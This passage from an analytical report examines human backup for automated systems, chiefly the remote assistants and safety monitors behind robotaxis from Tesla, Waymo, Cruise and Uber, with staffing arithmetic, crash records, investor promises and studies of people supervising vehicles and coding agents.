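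Koopman allows 45 seconds for a chaotic scene. If each 30-second request in the example took that much longer, the load at one request per vehicle-hour would rise from 25 to 62.5, and about a quarter of requests would have to wait. A company that counts only the time an agent spends clicking will underestimate the staff it needs.

### Experiments on supervising several systems

An agent responsible for 40 cars does not have to help all 40 at once. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates the fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for anything abnormal, from the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs, and then nobody watches the rest of the fleet while that person handles a request.

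Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested what happens when one person receives several requests at the same moment. In a simulator, 23 participants guided between one and four automated vehicles through motorway roadworks. They had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests in a trial, which they did by choosing a path the car suggested, placing points for it to follow, or drawing a path with the mouse.

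As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating rose from 5.50 with one request to 9.54 with four, on a 20-point scale. Choosing a suggested path gave the best results, and drawing one became much harder with four cars. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable. Real operators may manage fewer, because the participants were young and rested and the simulator had no network delay. But none of the participants had experience of remote control, so trained staff might do better.

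A better interface can help people keep track of more systems but may not make them better at catching errors. Long and colleagues had 16 developers work on two sets of programming tasks, one with their ordinary tools and the other with a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which AI agents needed attention. With the new tools, the average peak number of agents in use rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Neither condition required them to review the code, so the gain in speed doesn't show that they would have caught errors in it.

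In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested fault-finding directly by giving 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

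A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group was very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop fits Bainbridge's worry about reliable machines, since a single good result may be enough for people to relax.

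The timings in this study also matter for staffing. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but a manager who planned around the shorter time would still hire about half as many reviewers. The manager might not notice the shortage, because most of the participants who missed a fault felt sure of their work.

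That overconfidence is a reason to be cautious about interface research that relies on self-ratings. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people monitor automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Participants rated their own awareness higher with touch-based cues, with or without a visual display, than with a visual display alone, and the cues did not increase workload. But people who feel more aware may not catch more hazards.

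### Asking too rarely and taking the blame

A company can reduce the load on its agents by improving the software or by raising the threshold at which it requests help. Both changes lower the request rate, so both look like progress to an investor. Koopman warns that measuring how often robotaxis request help is "counterproductive to safety" if managers are under pressure to reduce the number.

Suppose the 3,000 cars in the example each run 15 hours a day, and their operator raises the threshold for asking for help so that requests fall from three per vehicle-hour to two. The queue disappears, and the cars make 45,000 fewer requests a day. If even one in 100,000 of those requests would have prevented a crash, the change causes a crash about every two days. But asking too often delays passengers and, as Koopman notes, makes the surge in requests larger in an emergency. The best threshold depends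 on what the suppressed requests were about, which a count of requests doesn't show.

When the backup fails, the person closest to the controls may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

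One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. News coverage focused more on human error than on the design of the control room or a recurring filter problem that managers had ignored. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but disagrees that their actions fully explain it.

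Elish saw the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A company might benefit from having a person present who can do too little to be a real backup, because that person satisfies a demand for human oversight and is easy to blame when something goes wrong. Elish allows that this can happen by accident, so an overloaded operator doesn't prove that the company planned it.

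### When fewer people are enough

Robotaxi operators now commonly argue that a safe stop removes the need for a quick human answer. Bainbridge's work partly supports them. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the machine should do it automatically. But an aircraft in flight cannot just stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. She thought failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

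The argument also depends on the system detecting when it needs help. Machine learning systems are prone to overconfidence in situations unlike their training data, and Koopman says many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed help. For example, cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. If the software does not detect a problem, it does not request help, so hiring more remote assistants would not prevent the failure unless they were also watching the cars.

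The system must also be able to reach the safe state, and that state must stay safe until someone can deal with the problem, even if hundreds of cars stop at once. A car can usually wait at the kerb but not on a railway crossing. Someone still has to move or restart the stopped cars, so the operator needs field staff as well as remote staff.

If all of this holds, a company can set its staffing by how long customers are willing to wait. The 24-second delay in the table would then be a minor annoyance for a passenger at the roadside. But a car that needed guidance while moving at 110 kilometres an hour would travel more than 700 metres before anyone answered. Colley and colleagues cite research that describes remote takeover within a few seconds at high speed as unsafe, and limits it to vehicles moving below about 10 miles an hour or already stopped at the roadside.

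A coding agent meets these conditions fairly easily if it waits for approval before doing anything irreversible, but pausing doesn't help after it has deleted the only copy of a database. A support bot can stop answering whenever it is unsure, but if the customer is trying to block a stolen bank card, the harm continues until a person picks up the case.

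## What has Tesla promised investors, and what backup does it run?

Tesla has repeatedly told investors that a large driverless taxi service was about a year away, and it has missed almost every deadline that has passed. It kept people in the cars for most of that time, but during 2026 it removed safety monitors from its robotaxis and began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which nobody at the scene can drive.

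### Forecasts and results

| Date | What Tesla told investors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, in about a dozen cars with monitors |
| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Eight cities in Texas and Florida by December 2026 |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | First paid rides without a monitor in late January 2026 |
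| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026, if regulators agreed | Eight cities in two states by early December |
| April 2026 | Driverless operation in about a dozen states by the end of 2026 | Two states by early December |
| July 2026 | 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents" so far | Nearly 2 million miles by the end of September |
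| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk made the 2019 forecast at an event for investors, and six years passed before Tesla carried a paying robotaxi passenger. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes the service as small when it opened in Austin. A month after the opening, Musk set the target of half the US population. The cars had by then driven just over 7,000 miles, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the July 2025 call.

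The target shrank as the deadlines passed. In January 2026, Musk expected to reach at least dozens of major cities by the end of the year, even if Tesla had to win approval from each city or state, according to MarketBeat. On the April earnings call, he hoped for a dozen states, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The count of eight cities comes from *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the 3 December shareholder meeting.

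Tesla's promises about customers' own cars have followed a similar course. In July 2025, Musk was confident that owners in several US cities would have unsupervised driving, in which nobody has to watch the road, by the end of that year. In April 2026, he guessed the fourth quarter. On the October call, the date moved to the following year, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. In December, Musk widened the promise, saying he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work all over the world in 2027, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

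Musk attached conditions to many of these forecasts and called some of them guesses. The missed dates are still useful evidence of how Tesla behaves when its software isn't ready for what it promised. Tesla had told investors that its cars would run without safety drivers in much of Austin by the end of 2025. It was not ready by then, so it kept the safety drivers and missed the date, although the first few cars ran without them only about three weeks later.

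### What investors ask about

Shareholders and analysts have asked about the monitors directly. The first investor question on the July 2025 call was about how fast Tesla would expand, in vehicles, cities and supervisors. Emmanuel Rosner, an analyst at Wolfe Research, later asked for the number of cars, miles driven and safety-critical interventions (times a person had to step in to prevent harm).

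Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the robotaxi programme, gave the mileage and said there had been no notable safety-critical incidents. He did not give the number of cars or of interventions. The missing intervention count matters more here, because a clean record can come from good software or from alert human monitors, and only that count would have helped investors tell which.

By April 2026, a shareholder wanted Tesla to move faster. If safety validation was the main bottleneck, the shareholder asked, "why not deploy thousands of vehicles to accelerate removal of the safety driver?" A larger fleet would collect evidence faster, but it would also have required thousands of extra monitors for a while. The shareholder was in effect asking Tesla to spend more on human backup at first so that it could eliminate that backup sooner.

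Elluswamy replied that Tesla was expanding its test fleet but also relied on customers' cars, which were about to reach 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Those customers have to supervise the software, so they act somewhat like unpaid safety monitors. Elluswamy also named problems that more test miles alone would not solve, such as robotaxis blocking junctions or dropping people off in slightly the wrong place.

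At the December meeting, an investor asked why Tesla's own fleet did not yet cover a wider area, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Musk answered that Tesla had to expand carefully and confirm that the cars could handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings.

### What the share price and the pay award reward

Tesla's shares fell by about 8% on the day after the July 2025 call. The fall may not have been a reaction to slow progress on robotaxis, because Tesla's managers also discussed other bad news on the call, including the end of a $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars, falling income from the sale of emissions credits, and a rise of about $300 million in tariff costs.

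The level of the share price is more informative than that one fall. Tesla closed at $424.76 on 3 December 2026, which valued the company at about $1.68 trillion. Its third-quarter earnings were 22 cents a share, according to *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华* (苏, 2026). At that rate, investors were paying about 480 times a year's earnings, or about 220 times on Tesla's adjusted measure of 48 cents a share.

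Investors who pay that much must expect profits from something Tesla barely sells yet. At the December meeting, Musk forecast that the humanoid robot Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab robotaxi about 15%, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). In July 2025, Musk had expected robotaxi revenue to affect the accounts by the end of 2026, but in April he said it would not be "super material" in 2026 and would probably become significant in 2027.

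Musk's pay depends more explicitly on robotaxis. The award that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes an operational milestone of a million robotaxis in commercial operation, along with targets for car deliveries, software subscriptions, humanoid robots and profit. 刘 reports that Musk's disclosed pay for 2025 was about $158 billion. US disclosure rules count share awards at their estimated value when the company grants them, so Musk has not received this money.

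On the July 2025 call, Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether Musk was comfortable with a stake of only 13%. Musk called it a major concern and said he hoped the next shareholder meeting would address it. An award paid in shares raises that stake, so Musk has reason to care about the milestones for control of the company as well as for the money.

At the 43 vehicles per agent that Waymo reports, a million Tesla robotaxis would need about 23,000 remote agents on duty at any moment, and so more than 90,000 employees to cover every shift. Tesla could employ fewer by improving its software or by overstretching its agents, and it would meet a target that counts only cars either way.

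Tesla is a long way from having to choose. More than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas in December, according to Modern Robotics.

### From monitors to remote drivers

Tesla removed its monitors in stages. It gave its first paid rides without one in the week before its earnings call on 28 January 2026, but a chase car followed at first. Someone in a chase car can watch the robotaxi and reach it quickly but is badly placed to prevent a crash. On the call, Musk said that the chase cars had stopped "maybe yesterday or so".

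Tesla's removal of the monitor, which investors heard about in January, applied to very few cars for the first six months. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla had driven a little over 380,000 miles without supervision by the July call, or about 2,100 miles a day. A taxi that covers 70,000 miles a year drives about 190 miles a day, so 11 busy taxis could have driven all of those miles. MarketBeat's summary of the January call put the fleet carrying paying passengers at more than 500 vehicles.

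By the end of September, Tesla's driverless total had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, 苏 reports. Tesla must have averaged about 23,000 driverless miles a day after the July call, 11 times its earlier rate.

Without a monitor in the car, the people who can move a robotaxi work remotely. Under the rules in Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Markey, they can drive the car only as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at up to 10 miles per hour. These limits keep most crashes minor, but they also prevent remote staff from taking over when a car makes a mistake in moving traffic, which was the monitor's job.

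The Cybercab, which entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026, depends even more on remote drivers than Tesla's other robotaxi, the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and pedals. If a Model Y stops across a junction, a Tesla employee or a police officer can in principle get in and drive it away. Musk told investors in January that the Cybercab "either drives itself or it does not drive", but in December he described Tesla's staff connecting to a stuck Cybercab and driving it like a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网.

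Remote driving is less of a last resort for a stuck Cybercab than the letter suggests, because the alternatives are to push the car or tow it. It also needs a working data connection, so Tesla would lose its main way to move stranded Cybercabs if the network failed.

### Selling the Cybercab

Private sales raise a further problem, because Cybercab owners are not trained remote drivers. Musk told the December meeting that it would be dangerous to open remote driving to everyone on the internet. Tesla is instead writing software that lets owners free their own stuck cars. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that Musk said, "We actually haven't finished the software," and expected it in a week or two.

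Musk blamed slow sales on the missing steering wheel and pedals. Here Tesla delayed a product because the backup was not ready. *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Musk had said on the October call that almost all Cybercabs would stay in Tesla's own fleet. In that fleet, Tesla's staff remain responsible for stuck cars.

But Tesla still planned to sell a few Cybercabs by the end of December. According to *« Je déteste perdre des paris »* (Lellouche, 2026), Musk told shareholders that this was partly to honour a personal bet with the YouTuber Marques Brownlee, who had promised to shave his head if he lost. A few cars will not do much harm if the software is late, but it is odd to let a bet help set the date for a car whose owner may have no way to take over if the software fails.

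On the day the Cybercab entered service, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the data Tesla had used to certify that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and some of the standards assume that a car has a driver. The inquiry will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests and, when Tesla asked for more time, allowed only 30 days, until 30 October. NHTSA has not found the Cybercab unsafe.

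### The crash record

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 such crashes in Austin over about eight months, according to Bloomberg. Yet on the April call Elluswamy said, "So far, we have zero incidents," and added that the NHTSA filing showed this too. Musk said the robotaxi expansion had not caused a single accidental injury.

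Both statements may be true of rides without a monitor, and Musk referred to unsupervised driving when he repeated the point later in the call. But the shareholder had asked about robotaxi safety data in general, and an investor could easily have taken the answer to cover the whole service. In that sense, the answer was wrong about crashes and probably about injuries. A safety monitor reported minor injuries after a crash in July 2025, according to *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

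For about a year, investors could not check what happened in these crashes. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that withheld every written account of its crashes as confidential business information. Tesla argued that publishing the accounts would harm it financially, and did not change this policy until May 2026.

The accounts were mostly favourable to Tesla. Electrek, often a critic of the company, concluded from them that Tesla was largely not at fault, because inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes. EVwire, an electric vehicle newsletter, counts 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour. In one, a city bus clipped a robotaxi's mirror, and in another, a motor scooter hit a parked car. Tesla reported no crashes for June 2026.

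The accounts also showed that Tesla's remote drivers had crashed cars. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote driver took over, accelerated to 8 miles per hour, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* describes both crashes and a third in Houston, where a remotely driven car hit a stump.

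Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. Each car therefore hit something despite having two people backing it up, one of whom could see the obstacle directly. The monitors may have assumed the remote driver had seen the obstacle, or they may have had too little time to react. Either way, a second person adds less protection if each relies on the other.

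Both cars were also within Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour. The limit probably reduced the damage, but the remote drivers still did not have enough time. At 9 miles per hour, a car moves about 1.2 metres during a signal delay of 300 milliseconds, around the longest that operators reported to Senator Markey. That is far enough to hit a nearby kerb or barricade.

Three of the 22 reports describe remote-driving crashes. These probably come from a tiny fraction of the fleet's mileage, because Tesla's staff drive remotely only over short distances and at low speed. Remote drivers also get the hardest situations, because they take over after the software has failed to find a way out. The crashes are therefore fairly good evidence that the task is difficult, but weak evidence that the staff are careless. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical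 of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports available by late November.

The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a test driver, so a count limited to driverless rides would leave them out.

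Crash reports also miss risky driving that doesn't end in a collision. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools while children are arriving or leaving (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

### Did validation set the pace?

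Tesla says it is expanding slowly because it will not remove people until it has shown that the cars are safe without them. "The limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation," Musk said in April. The missed dates support this explanation. If Tesla had cared only about its forecasts, it could have removed the monitors throughout Austin in December 2025, but it did not.

Tesla's later results are also good. Its first robotaxi safety report covers 22 January to 18 October 2026, and 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) gives the main figures: no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the distance at 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles). According to the summary, human drivers would have had about nine crashes with injuries over that distance.

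If those figures are right, luck is an unlikely explanation. A driver who averages nine injury crashes over a given distance has about a one in 8,000 chance of having none. The comparison is weaker because Tesla chooses where and when its robotaxis run, and human drivers don't report every crash to the police. The distance is also far too short to compare deaths, since American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles per death. The report's figures cover the cars together with their remote staff, so they cannot show how safe the software would be with less human backup.

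The evidence was much weaker when Tesla began its rapid expansion. By the same benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.1 injury crashes in the 380,000 miles that Tesla reported in July. A driver no safer than average would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Any good grounds Tesla had for multiplying its driverless mileage in the following weeks must have come mainly from supervised driving, including the customers' cars that Elluswamy had mentioned.

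Those data may leave out some of the worst crashes. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla receives no data after some FSD crashes, reportedly including several fatal ones. Supervised miles also show only how the car performs when a person is ready to correct it. To estimate how it would behave alone, Tesla has to judge what would have happened without each correction. Tesla did not give Rosner the number of corrections when he asked.

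Other obstacles could have caused the same delays. Tesla needed charging and service centres, and in some places regulators' approval. In April, Musk was still promising major software improvements, so some of what Tesla calls validation may have been time spent waiting for software that worked well enough. Tesla may still have been cautious, but these other explanations make the missed dates weaker evidence of it.

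This kind of validation also deals mainly with crashes, but much of the work of human backup begins after a car has stopped safely in a bad place. By the December meeting, Tesla had carried paying passengers in Cybercabs for three months, and its own remote staff were still the only people who could drive one out of such a place.

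## Who stands behind the cars of Uber, Cruise, Waymo and the Chinese operators?

Other companies had tested their human backup on public roads before Tesla did, sometimes with bad results. Uber cut the number of people in its test cars a few months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise employed plenty of support staff, but one of its cars moved dangerously before any of them could intervene. Waymo's remote team could not keep up with requests during a power cut, and Baidu's cars in Wuhan appear to have lost their connection to the company.

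### Uber's second operator

In early 2018, Uber was reporting quarterly losses that few companies had ever matched. Fortune (2018) reported in the week after the crash that self-driving cars were supposed to end those losses by eliminating drivers' pay, and the company planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December.

Uber's programme was well behind. Autofile, drawing on documents obtained by the New York Times, reports that Uber was struggling to get its cars in Arizona to average 20 kilometres between interventions by the person at the wheel. Waymo had reported nearly 9,000 kilometres for its tests in California. Companies count interventions differently, so the gap may be smaller, but 20 kilometres is a low target for a company that hoped to remove the driver within the year. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was also due to visit in April, and local managers wanted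 to give him a ride without glitches.

Uber's test cars used to carry two employees, one at the wheel and one who took notes on the software's behavior. Less than five months before the crash, the company cut this to one, according to Fortune (2019), while Cruise still used two. Uber said the second person's main task was to annotate interventions, which staff could do later from the car's logs. The change worried some employees, Matousek reports in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*.

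The explanation left out that a second person watches the road too, and makes it awkward for the first to look at a phone. The remaining operator also had a harder job than the intervention figures suggest. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, a car that met Uber's target would need help about once every 40 minutes, and most people can't watch attentively for a rare event for that long.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an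 emergency, but the operator was looking at a phone.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, warned managers in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Fortune also reports that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February.

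Uber cut its human backup from two people per car to one. The evidence linking this to investors is weak. No public document shows that anyone at Uber removed the second operator to please shareholders, and the wages saved were trivial compared with the company's losses. The change more likely helped Uber by speeding up testing, because the same staff could run twice as many cars and collect evidence faster for a December launch. That launch date came from a plan to repair Uber's finances, so investor pressure may have affected testing indirectly. A second operator also might not have saved Herzberg. In Tesla's remote-driving crashes in Austin, each car hit something even though two people were responsible for it.

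Uber stopped its tests after the crash. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in every car. It told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, but Uber handed the unit over to Aurora at the end of 2020. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, an outcome close to the one Elish had feared.

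### Cruise and the $50 billion target

General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, told investors in October 2021 that the robotaxi company could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise also aimed for $1 billion in 2025. It was far from either figure in 2023, when it lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months.

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on an internet forum that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that reducing this further would save little money. The company told CNBC that it had one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

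Cruise's two staffing figures, 1.5 workers per car and one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, are probably both right, though they seem to conflict. Cruise had about 400 cars, so the first figure implies 600 workers. The second implies 20 to 27 assistants on duty, or perhaps 100 employed to cover every shift. The other 500 workers would have cleaned, charged, repaired and retrieved cars, so an investor who heard only the second figure would have missed most of the labour.

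Cruise's remote team was not obviously understaffed. If each car needed help 3% of the time, an assistant covering 20 cars would be busy for 60% of a shift, which leaves a reasonable margin on ordinary days.

The failure that ended the business had little to do with staff numbers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as programmed for such crashes. As it moved, it dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

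Pulling over was a sensible rule for most collisions, especially as San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars stopping in the road. But the car pulled over without first checking with a person. More remote assistants would have made no difference unless Cruise had designed the car to wait for one of them.

Cruise made matters worse in its dealings with regulators. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of not showing it the video of the dragging. Cruise said it had. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging. The firm found no proof that they meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, misjudgments and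 an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the rule so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its cars returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel. Cruise was supposed to earn $1 billion in 2025, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited the growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

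GM's investors had heard a revenue forecast that only rapid growth could meet, and Cruise expanded quickly while it still employed more operations workers than it had cars. In this case, the forecast seems to have affected the pace of expansion more than the size of the human backup.

### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes a narrower promise than Tesla or Cruise did. It says that its software does all the driving, and it openly describes the people who advise it. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026 explains what happens when a car is unsure:

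1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a partly blocked street, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed with confidence.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. No agent watches a particular car beforehand.
3. The car stays in control while it waits, and goes on trying to answer its own question. In the vast majority of cases, it succeeds before the agent replies.
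4. If it has not, the agent sends a piece of information or advice. Some requests only involve checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment. It can follow the advice, delay it or reject it, and the agent returns to the pool.

The exchange usually takes seconds. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, and the car waits for a cyclist to cross it before going ahead.

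A smaller group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, towing and calls with the police. Its members can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at set angles, but Waymo said it had never done this outside training.

About 70 remote agents were on duty for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of the remote workforce was in the Philippines, and the rest worked in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo put the typical one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. A more serious concern is that the overseas agents need only a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules.

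These figures give a rough limit on how often the cars could have been getting help. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, the agents could answer one for every five miles driven and still be idle more than 40% of the time. That is the lowest rate in the New York Times's range for Cruise, so Waymo's staffing does not show that its cars needed less help than Cruise's.

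Waymo told the senator that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. The fleet has since grown, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 60 vehicles instead of 43.

### The San Francisco blackout

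On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be half the six-city fleet Waymo reported two months later, so the count may include cars that stalled more than once.

Someone had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders handled at least two of these retrievals. Three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

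Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. If 1,500 cars had sent requests at the same moment, each of 70 agents would have had about 21 to answer.

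The event that stopped the cars also delayed help for the people who needed to move them. Waymo told the city that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, another part of the backup, and officials said they had once waited almost an hour for a response.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its own. The wireless network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion they received. Smith also suspected that operators manage their queues badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who helped them in the wrong order would have achieved nothing. Waymo confirmed the backlog but did not explain how it ordered the requests.

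Under the industry's standard, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith also argues that a car labelled level 4 may really be level 3 if it waits for advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop. If Smith is right, the car's safety depends partly on its remote agents, and a shortage of them is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience to passengers.

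Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests, which it had introduced in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

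Fewer confirmations would have shortened the queue, and 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary. However, Waymo did not say how often agents had answered that it was not safe to go. If they almost never did, the company removed a formality, but if they did so one time in a hundred, it removed a safety check because too few people were available to perform it.

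Waymo also declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would have more capacity to respond, or how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet. The last refusal is odd, because it had published its operator count and fleet size two weeks earlier. Outsiders still don't know how many agents are available per active car on a bad day, and Waymo treats its staffing ratios as confidential.

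### The school bus

A Waymo car, relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, passed a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB published its findings on the incident on 3 March 2026. Two weeks earlier, citing confidentiality, Waymo had refused to describe to Senator Markey any incident in which remote assistance had played a part.

All seven companies that Markey questioned said their software would reject dangerous advice. The school bus case shows why this protection is incomplete. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an agent's answer to a question its own software could not settle. An agent's mistake is therefore most likely to get through when the car depends on the agent.

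Markey's office asked whether the agent had held an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. If the lack of a licence or a slow connection was to blame, the agent lacked training or current information, and extra staff would not have helped.

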